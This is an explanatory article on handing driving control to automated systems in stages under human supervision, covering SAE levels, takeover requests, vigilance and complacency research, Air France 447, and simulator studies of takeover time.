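# Handing control to autonomous systems in stages while a human supervises

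## What is handed over, and in which stages

Staged handover is the gradual transfer of control from a person to a machine, with the person watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. In many cars, software already steers and holds the speed on motorways while the driver watches the road. Engineers have also staged the transfer in lorries that follow each other in close formation, in airliners, and in driverless taxis that began with a safety driver behind the wheel. The intermediate stage always relies on a human supervisor to notice trouble and act, so its safety depends a good deal on how well a person can do that job.

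In a handover, the human passes a task to the automation, and in a takeover, the human takes back control. Official texts use these words more loosely. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* refers to a driver who hands over control to the vehicle. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which contains the United Nations rules for approving the same motorway systems, uses "handed over" when control returns from the system to the driver.

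### The parts of the driving task

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. It lists six activities as the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The list excludes choosing the destination and route.

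Four parts are enough to follow who does what: steering, speed control, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and the fallback. The fallback is the person or system that must make the vehicle safe when the automation reaches its limit. SAE International treats this as a separate ability because a system that drives well in the right conditions may still be unable to cope outside them or when a sensor breaks.

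| Level | Steering | Speed control | Watching the road | Fallback | The human's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | System or driver | Driver or system | Driver | Driver | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial automation | System | System | Driver | Driver | Supervises throughout |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | System | Human, when asked | Need not watch, must be ready |
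| 4, high automation | System | System | System | System | Passenger |

At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Conventional cruise control and automatic emergency braking are both Level 0, the first because it does not respond to traffic and the second because it acts only for a moment. Level 5, which is not in the table, is Level 4 without limits on where and when the system can drive.

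The levels record what the designers intend. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. By definition, someone in a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over even if they fall asleep. Levels apply to individual features, so one car can offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic jam system at Level 3 and automatic valet parking at Level 4. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) looked at drivers, manufacturers and policymakers, and found a gap between the clarity that the taxonomy offers and what its users understand by it. It also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to find.

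### Older scales of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* set out a ten-step scale of automation based on who decides and who acts. At the lowest step, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves. One step higher, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest step, it acts without regard to the human.

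In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied such a scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A machine can do nearly all of one and hardly any of another, which the SAE levels are too coarse to show. One example is the speed assistance in Ford's Mustang Mach-E, which the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The car gathers and analyses the information, using a camera and a digital map to find the posted speed limit. The driver makes a large part of the decision by choosing a tolerance of up to 20 mph above or below that limit, and the car then holds the resulting speed. The car's collision warning also gathers and analyses information, but it leaves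 deciding and acting to the driver.

### Three ways to stage a handover

A manufacturer can hand over driving one function at a time, following the order of the table, starting with speed control, then steering, then monitoring the road, and finally the fallback. However, SAE International warns that the level numbers don't imply an order of deployment and that a higher level is not a better one. The scheme allows a company to go straight to Level 4.

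Companies can also stage automation by operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which engineers design a system. A company can automate a great deal under narrow conditions and then widen them, say from the motorway to the city. Regulators can also widen the conditions they permit. The original United Nations regulation capped automated lane keeping at 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows 130 km/h, but still only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The difficulty of building a system depends on its operating conditions as much as on its level of automation. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer.

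The remaining choice is how closely a human supervises: with hands on the wheel, with hands off, with eyes off the road, from a distance, or not at all. Hands-on and hands-off supervision are both Level 2, and BlueCruise, the partial automation in Ford's Mach-E, has a mode for each. The NTSB describes the difference between the two modes as follows.

| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
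| Roads | Any type of road | Mapped, limited-access highways |
| Top cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |
| How the car checks the driver | Force on the steering wheel, and gaze | Gaze only |

Ford loosened the supervision and narrowed the operating conditions in the same step. The SAE level registers neither change.

From Level 3 up, the person in the driver's seat may take their eyes off the road while the system is driving. People can also supervise from a distance, in two ways that are easily confused. In what SAE International calls remote assistance, the human advises and the software keeps driving. For example, if a driverless vehicle stops before an object that looks too large to drive over, a remote worker can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and clear the vehicle to go on. In remote driving, the distant human steers and brakes, and SAE International does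 not count this as automation. Driverless fleets come closest to having no supervisor, although they too can keep remote workers for cases like the empty bag.

Supervision can also be closer than the level suggests. A prototype designed for Level 4 keeps that label during road tests, even when a test driver sits behind the wheel and monitors it as closely as any driver of a Level 2 system.

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other closely and coordinate their speed by radio. A human who takes over inside a platoon may be unable to drive safely at such short gaps, so SAE International allows a Level 4 system to steer the vehicle out of the line before handing back control.

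### One cycle on a motorway

A hypothetical car has a Level 2 system that works like BlueCruise and a Level 3 system that meets the UN regulation. The driver steers up the slip road and joins the motorway by hand. The Level 2 system will engage once it detects lane markings on both sides, the car centred between them, the driver's gaze on the road ahead and a hand on the wheel. In this first handover, the car takes over steering and speed control. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to supervise. A driver monitoring system (sensors and software that assess whether the driver is attentive, and warn if not) tracks the driver's eyes. Ford's version gives an alert when the driver looks away for five seconds without a break.

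Some miles later, the driver activates the Level 3 system. In this second handover, the car also takes over watching the road, and the driver can start a film on the dashboard screen.

When the lane markings begin to fade, an example SAE International uses, the system can bridge a short gap with its digital map or by following the vehicle ahead. If the gap is longer, it issues a takeover request, which signals the human to resume control. The United Nations lists missing lane markings among "unplanned events", which the system cannot know of in advance but which are very likely to happen sooner or later. Other examples are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles and a load falling from a lorry. A planned takeover follows from something known when the trip begins, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, so the system can issue the request at a comfortable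 moment. It cannot issue a request for a fallen load until its sensors detect the load.

Under the UN regulation the film must stop as soon as the request appears. The time budget is how long the driver then has before the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers usually stop measuring when the steering wheel has turned by more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. Others stop earlier, when the hands return to the wheel, so figures from different studies do not always measure the same thing. Even the stricter measure detects only movement, and a driver can turn the wheel by two degrees well before understanding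 the traffic.

If the driver responds in time, the takeover is complete and the driver can engage the system again once conditions allow. Under the UN regulation, the driver can also override the system at any moment without waiting for a request.

If the driver does not respond, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means automatically slowing, stopping or pulling over. The United Nations lists both the hard shoulder and the car's current lane as possible stopping places, though a stationary car in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. SAE International's definition of Level 3 is less demanding. It requires the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, but an automatic stop after that is optional. A car described only as "Level 3" may therefore not stop by itself if the driver never responds.

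At Level 4 the system must always be able to reach a safe stop by itself. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, distinguishes trips where safety depends on the human driving when prompted from trips where the human must do so only to reach the destination.

### Who has to notice trouble

In moving from Level 2 to Level 3, the driver hands one more task to the system, watching the road, along with the responsibility for noticing that something has gone wrong.

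At Level 2 the driver has to catch whatever the system misses, often with no sign that it has missed anything. Above 65 mph, for example, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. The NTSB reports that Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars at such speeds, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Ford also would not expect automatic emergency braking to respond reliably to the stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. An automation error that comes with no warning or takeover request is called a silent failure. Under SAE International's definitions this one would not count as a "system failure", since it follows from the limits of the design, but the driver still has to notice the stopped car and brake.

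At Level 3 the human only needs to be receptive. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm when it rings without having watched it beforehand. The system must detect when it is reaching its limits and request help early enough. It must also prevent itself from being engaged outside its operating conditions, a judgement largely left to the driver at Level 2. The person in the driver's seat must still react without a request if a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

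Level 3 works as long as the system can detect when it is in difficulty. A silent failure is more dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2, because the one person who might have seen it coming is allowed to look away. At Level 2 the driver is still supposed to watch the road, so safety depends on whether people keep watching when the system seldom needs them. National rules determine who is legally responsible when they do not; SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal.

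## Theory: why supervision can weaken as automation improves

Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists doubted that people could keep watching a machine that seldom needs their help. Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate the easy part of the work and leave them the rare, hard tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. In a plant, these tasks may be start-up and the response to faults. For a driver using Ford's BlueCruise at high speed, one such task is braking for a stopped car that the system does not respond to.

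Skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Someone who has only watched for months may perform like a beginner when they take over. The loss matters because an operator usually has to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual treatment. The operator then cannot easily tell whether odd readings come from a worsening fault or from their own clumsy correction.

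Operators also lose knowledge of a plant when they stop controlling it by hand, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of supervisors who had been manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Most of today's drivers resemble those supervisors because they learned to drive without much automation.

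A supervisor also lacks the up-to-date picture that comes with being in control. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over at once must decide with very little information, and on a motorway has only seconds to do it.

A supervisor has to notice trouble before responding to it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the supervisor cannot check those decisions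 as they are made and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

Some of Bainbridge's remedies reappear in cars. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically, and the minimal risk manoeuvre is based on this idea. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down and has to be stabilised. A car falls between these cases because it can stop, but possibly in a live lane. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and argued that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Automation should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover the process.

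Operators could keep their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by practising in a simulator. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, in which a human rarely has to intervene, may require the most spending on human training. Car manufacturers, by contrast, sell partial automation to anyone with an ordinary driving licence.

*Ironies of Automation* makes an argument but reports few measurements of its own. It makes separate claims about attention and skill, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

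### Why people stop watching

People detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge's source for it was Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once, and they missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour than during it.

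The people watching the clock still caught most of the signals, so Bainbridge's word for this kind of monitoring, "impossible", is too strong. The clock face was also much duller than a road, where the view changes and a driver has other reasons to look. Psychologists disagree about why watchers miss signals. Some think monotony lets the mind wander, and others think sustained watching is hard work that uses up mental capacity.

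Besides fatigue, supervision can weaken through complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues had people steer a cursor, manage fuel and supervise an automatic engine monitor. Participants whose monitor had constant reliability missed many more of its failures than those whose monitor alternated between high and low reliability. When supervising the monitor was their only task, people detected nearly all the failures.

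Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes complacency as a way of dividing attention rather than as laziness. If checking almost never reveals a problem, attention is more useful on other tasks. Each time a supervisor skips checking and nothing goes wrong, the next check seems less necessary, so the habit grows stronger. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

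Rest won't cure complacency, because a driver who returns from a coffee break has recovered from the vigilance decrement but trusts the car as much as before. Making the automation fail more often isn't a sensible cure either. Bainbridge considered using artificial failures to keep operators alert but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system. In one study Bainbridge described, operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

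Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) combines these ideas under the name "automation conundrum". The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its human supervisor is to know what is going on and be able to take over. Endsley calls this knowledge "situation awareness". It covers perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. A driver may see brake lights ahead (perception) without realizing that their own car is not slowing down (understanding). Reliability weakens awareness because people come to trust the system and can turn their attention to other things. Passive watching weakens it further, because people take in less of a situation when they are not choosing the actions themselves.

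The conundrum is a claim about probabilities, so it allows that supervisors will often catch a failure. It applies only during the stages when the automation still needs a human to step in.

### Eighteen experiments and a nuclear control room

Researchers have tested the "lumberjack effect", which is closely related to the conundrum and named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with a computer aid that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. With a more automated aid, the surgeon should be faster and more accurate while it works, but worse off when it fails. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given function, or when it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to deciding and acting.

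Their 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by results, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They used a correlation, Kendall's tau, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means that the measured result rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means no relation.

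| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All the effects were in the direction expected from the lumberjack effect. The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. The effect on performance after a failure was significant (p = 0.03), but the effect on situation awareness was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the effect on workload was not significant. The tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to confirm an effect in the expected direction. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes earlier findings on workload in studies of cars as mixed.

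The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that supplies information with automation that chooses the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though the second figure is an average of only two results, because the other four experiments didn't measure how well people did the task by hand after a failure. If that is right, designers who worry about failures should leave people some part in deciding what to do. A Level 2 car is well past the point of only supplying information, since it chooses and carries out the steering and braking.

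The method uses only ranks, so it shows the direction of an effect but not its size. A tau of −0.34 cannot be used to calculate how many more failures a supervisor will miss. The experiments also varied how much the automation did, whereas Endsley's conundrum is partly about how rarely it fails. According to slides from NASA, the harm is greatest at the first failure, so an experiment that includes many failures in one session may underestimate the problem for a driver who has never seen one.

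The main objection, made by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of the four involved military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. None of the four found that more automation harmed situation awareness or performance after a failure, though not all of them measured both. Only the pilots did better in routine work with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the effect may hold for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but see little evidence for it in complex work. They also doubt that designers can use a single scale of automation. Several airlines gave up rigid levels because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in ways that cannot be ranked from low to high automation.

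Small samples weaken this reading of the four experiments. One had only six participants, too few for a null result to show much. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore ran a more realistic test. Licensed crews worked through procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, using a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. Neither workload nor performance when something failed changed in the expected way.

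Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the fault was in a plant valve and the procedure system kept working. It is hardly surprising that a working aid does not make people worse at dealing with a broken valve. The equivalent in a car would be a tyre bursting while the automatic steering works perfectly. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a faulty sensor can disable the automation that depends on it, but the experiment did leave out failure of the automation itself, which is the case that matters most for the theory.

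They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which was based on asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and eight crews might have been too few to reveal a real difference. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

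*The Harder They Fall?* (2020) responds to these objections and maintains the sceptical conclusion about complex work. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) had already defended the trade-off as a useful guide to design. Wickens and colleagues concede that the original meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they consider its application to complex work an open question.

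Neither side studied anything very close to driving. A nuclear crew has several trained people, written procedures and little reason to look at a phone, whereas a driver usually supervises alone, without special training, and can easily find something else to do. Competing tasks encouraged complacency in the laboratory. The student experiments may therefore be a better guide to drivers than the nuclear simulator, even though the simulator was far more realistic for its own industry.

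### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so studying them can test Bainbridge's claim that skills decay. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using different amounts of automation. The researchers graded the pilots' flying and asked what they were thinking about as they flew.

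The pilots' hand-flying held up better than one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

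That link suggests that supervising actively may preserve the thinking skills, but it is a correlation among 16 people, and pilots whose minds wander could be weaker at these tasks for some other reason. The study also tested pilots at only one point in their careers and did not follow them as they lost practice. Still, it shows why a simple test of whether someone can still steer would miss much of what a supervisor needs.

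The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows what can happen when this thinking fails. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Two co-pilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested.

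The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but did not identify the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

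The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and the crew had minutes to respond, far longer than a driver would normally get on a motorway. They took control without working out what was happening. That failure to diagnose the problem resembles the weakness that Casner and colleagues later found, since one task in their study was to recognise a failed instrument.

Skill loss is only one possible explanation. The final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, found that the co-pilots had received no training at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so they may have lacked these skills from the start. The aircraft also gave them confusing cues. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers rejected the data and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger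 it.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to argue that human factors specialists should concentrate on how well the cockpit shows what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed. On this view, more practice would only partly help prevent an accident like Air France 447, because even a skilled crew needs instruments that make the situation clear.

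### When a better system is less safe

Simple arithmetic shows how these weaknesses could cancel out an improvement in the automation:

**uncaught failures per mile = failures per mile × share of failures that the supervisor misses**

A supervisor can "miss" a failure, in the sense used here, either by not noticing it or by noticing it and then mishandling it, as the crew of Air France 447 did. The share of failures missed can therefore be high even when the supervisor is fairly attentive. A driver who notices 90% of failures and correctly handles 90% of those still misses 19% of all failures.

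Suppose a car's automated system fails once every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1% of the failures. One failure then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. Engineers improve the system so that it fails only once every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor relaxes and misses 20%. One failure now goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the system fails a tenth as often. The table extends the example to two more systems, and all the figures here and in the table are invented.

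| The system fails once every | Supervisor misses | Uncaught failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 miles | 20% | 20 |
| 100,000 miles | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 miles | 100% | 1 |

Better automation improves safety whenever the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. The second system failed a tenth as often as the first, so it would have been safer if the supervisor had missed less than 10% of its failures. Because a supervisor cannot miss more than 100% of failures, a system that fails less than once every 100,000 miles is safer than the first system even if nobody is watching. Before that point, the danger is that the system still needs supervision but fails too rarely to keep the supervisor's attention.

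Whether real systems pass through such a range depends on how steeply the miss rate rises, which neither the theory nor the meta-analysis quantifies.

The formula also assumes that all failures are equally serious and that the car always drives on the same roads. Engineers may fix the easy failures first, leaving ones that a person would also find hard to handle. The miss rate would then rise even if the driver's attention did not slip. The formula also counts every failure as either caught or missed, so it doesn't account for a driver who brakes late and has a milder crash. It includes only failures of the automation, so it leaves out crashes that the automation prevents by driving better than a person and crashes that a supervisor causes by stepping in when nothing was wrong. It can show that one supervised system is less safe than another, but not that either is less safe than driving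 by hand.

The failure rate alone does not determine the miss rate. If driver monitoring kept the miss rate at 5% in the second system, the driver would miss one failure every 200,000 miles, and the improved car would be twice as safe as the original.

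## Experiments in which the system asks the driver to take over

A takeover request relieves the driver of one part of supervision, which is noticing that something is wrong. The driver must still stop any other task, work out what is happening on the road and act before the time budget runs out. Researchers have studied takeover requests in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They have learned a good deal about how soon drivers first use the controls, but less about how well they drive afterwards. Failures without a request are harder for drivers to handle, and researchers study them separately.

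### A typical experiment

The procedure in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) is typical. Participants sit in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, and the simulated car drives itself while they do a side task. At a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into each session, the car issues a takeover request. A crash blocks the lane ahead, and the car would reach it in seven seconds. The participant has to take control, change lanes to get past the crash and hand control back to the car. Each participant does this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and side tasks.

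Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, used the same design with 57 drivers. The simulated car travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway, so it covered a little under 200 metres in seven seconds. The takeover request was three beeps and a written message on the windscreen. For the side task, drivers watched a blue box change position and pressed a button whenever it returned to where it had been a set number of steps earlier. Raising that number from zero to two made the task more demanding on memory. After each takeover, the drivers rated the risk and their own performance, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

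Takeover time measures only how soon the driver responds. To judge how well the driver responds, researchers also record how hard the driver brakes, how far the steering wheel turns and the minimum time to collision, which is how many seconds the car was from an impact at the closest point. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators of takeover quality, with no accepted standard among them. The indicators can also conflict. Braking abruptly can lengthen the minimum time to collision, which suggests a safer takeover, but it is uncomfortable and gives the traffic behind less time to react.

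### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The data were 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of people under one set of conditions. The study weighted every experiment equally so that the few with more than 100 participants would not dominate the many with about 20.

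They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a side task, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect. They then looked for correlations across all 520 averages. Finally, they fitted a statistical model to the same averages that included several factors at once and allowed typical speed to differ between experiments.

Drivers took over faster, on average, in situations that required a complicated decision (2.66 seconds) than in those where they only had to keep the car in its lane (3.43 seconds). This was probably because the complicated situations were also more urgent, so the correlations alone would have been misleading.

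The average takeover time across all 520 conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Since these are group averages, individual drivers must have varied even more. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which the drivers had little reason to hurry, so it doesn't show that some people need 20 seconds to react.

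The comparisons within experiments gave the following results.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Side task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Visual side task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
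| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Any takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal are less certain than the others because each comes from five or fewer experiments. Warnings that pointed towards the hazard did not make drivers respond faster, though they could help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

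Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover more than looking at a screen does, so watching a film on a mounted screen would be safer than watching it on a phone. Moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request, and the delay grows with the distance the arms have to travel. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that drivers take over more slowly when a task occupies their eyes and mind, and more slowly still when it occupies their hands too. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

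Drivers take longer to respond when they have a larger time budget because they use the extra time, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their posture before taking control. A slow response can therefore mean that the driver saw no need to hurry, not that they were unable to act faster. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example from a simulated car that displayed a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds before it would stop driving, with no hazard in view. Some participants waited until the countdown ended.

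Practice is a reason to be careful with all of these averages. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had just done one. The owner of a Level 3 car might go for months without an urgent request, so their response would be closer to a first attempt.

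Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people generally react more slowly, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in a side task. In Liang and colleagues' review, one experiment found no difference between age groups, while another found that young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds and old drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds.

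The statistical model predicts a baseline takeover time of 2.15 seconds when the situation is urgent, the request is audible, there is no relevant traffic and the driver is looking at a hands-free task. Because the model uses the logarithm of takeover time, its effects multiply. A handheld device adds about 26% and traffic about 20%, so the model predicts that a driver holding a phone on a busy road would take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds. The true figure could be higher, because the model has no term for any extra delay when a handheld phone and traffic are combined.

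### The drivers who run out of time

Whether a seven-second budget is safe depends on the slowest drivers more than on the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Takeover times have a right-skewed distribution, in which most drivers respond a little faster than the average and a few take much longer. Zhang and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation, so conditions that slow drivers down also tend to make their takeover times vary more.

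An invented example shows how much the slow drivers matter. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The parameters of that bell curve are:

**σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3.0)²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472**

**μ = ln(3.0) − σ² ÷ 2 = 0.987**

The median driver takes over in 2.7 seconds. The share of drivers who need longer than a time budget B is 1 − Φ((ln B − μ) ÷ σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For a budget of five seconds, the expression in brackets is 1.32, so 9% of drivers take over too late. The table compares this with an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

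| Time budget | Too late, lognormal | Too late, ordinary bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 7 s | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | Less than 0.001% |

If drivers have five seconds to take over, the shape of the distribution hardly affects the share who fail to do so in time. If they have seven seconds, about five times as many are late under the skewed distribution. The system would have to give drivers about 11.5 seconds to reduce the share who are late to one in 1,000.

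These figures are illustrative. The standard deviation is realistic, since several experiments report one of about half the mean, but nobody has shown that individual drivers follow this curve. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their data better than a bell curve did, but their data were group averages, not results for individual drivers, and they warned against using their results to set a safe time budget. Not all the slow drivers would crash, because a car that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre can brake for them.

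Published averages may also leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time and researchers often exclude that driver. In one of their two studies, Gomaa and colleagues gave 29 participants seven seconds to press a button on the steering wheel before the car would hit an obstacle. The participants missed 18 requests, about 8% of the total, and 11 of those were in the city. When they did respond, they took an average of 2.9 seconds on fast rural roads and 2.4 seconds in the city, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers counted each missed request as seven seconds, the averages rose to 3.2 and 2.9 seconds and the difference was no longer significant.

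The researchers used eye movements to divide the participants into two groups of nearly equal size, and 14 of the 18 missed warnings came from the group that spent longer looking at the side task. Twelve of those 14 appeared on a tablet beside the steering wheel rather than in the driver's line of sight. A warning that works for most people may therefore fail repeatedly for those who are most absorbed in something else.

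### After the first input

A driver who touches the controls in time still needs time to avoid the hazard. If steering round an obstacle takes two seconds, a seven-second warning leaves five seconds to take over. In the invented example, the share of drivers who take over too late then rises from 2% to 9%.

All 57 drivers in Liang and colleagues' experiment avoided the crash ahead. When there was more traffic, they braked harder, turned the wheel further and came closer to a collision, although they had the same seven seconds to take over. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision, but didn't significantly change their braking or steering. If the researchers had recorded only whether the drivers crashed, the conditions would have looked equally safe.

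In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) timed 38 drivers from their first input until they had either stopped or got past the hazard, a period that takeover time doesn't include. With no side task, this took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and about 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian. A conversation or a spoken memory task made no significant difference to how long they took.

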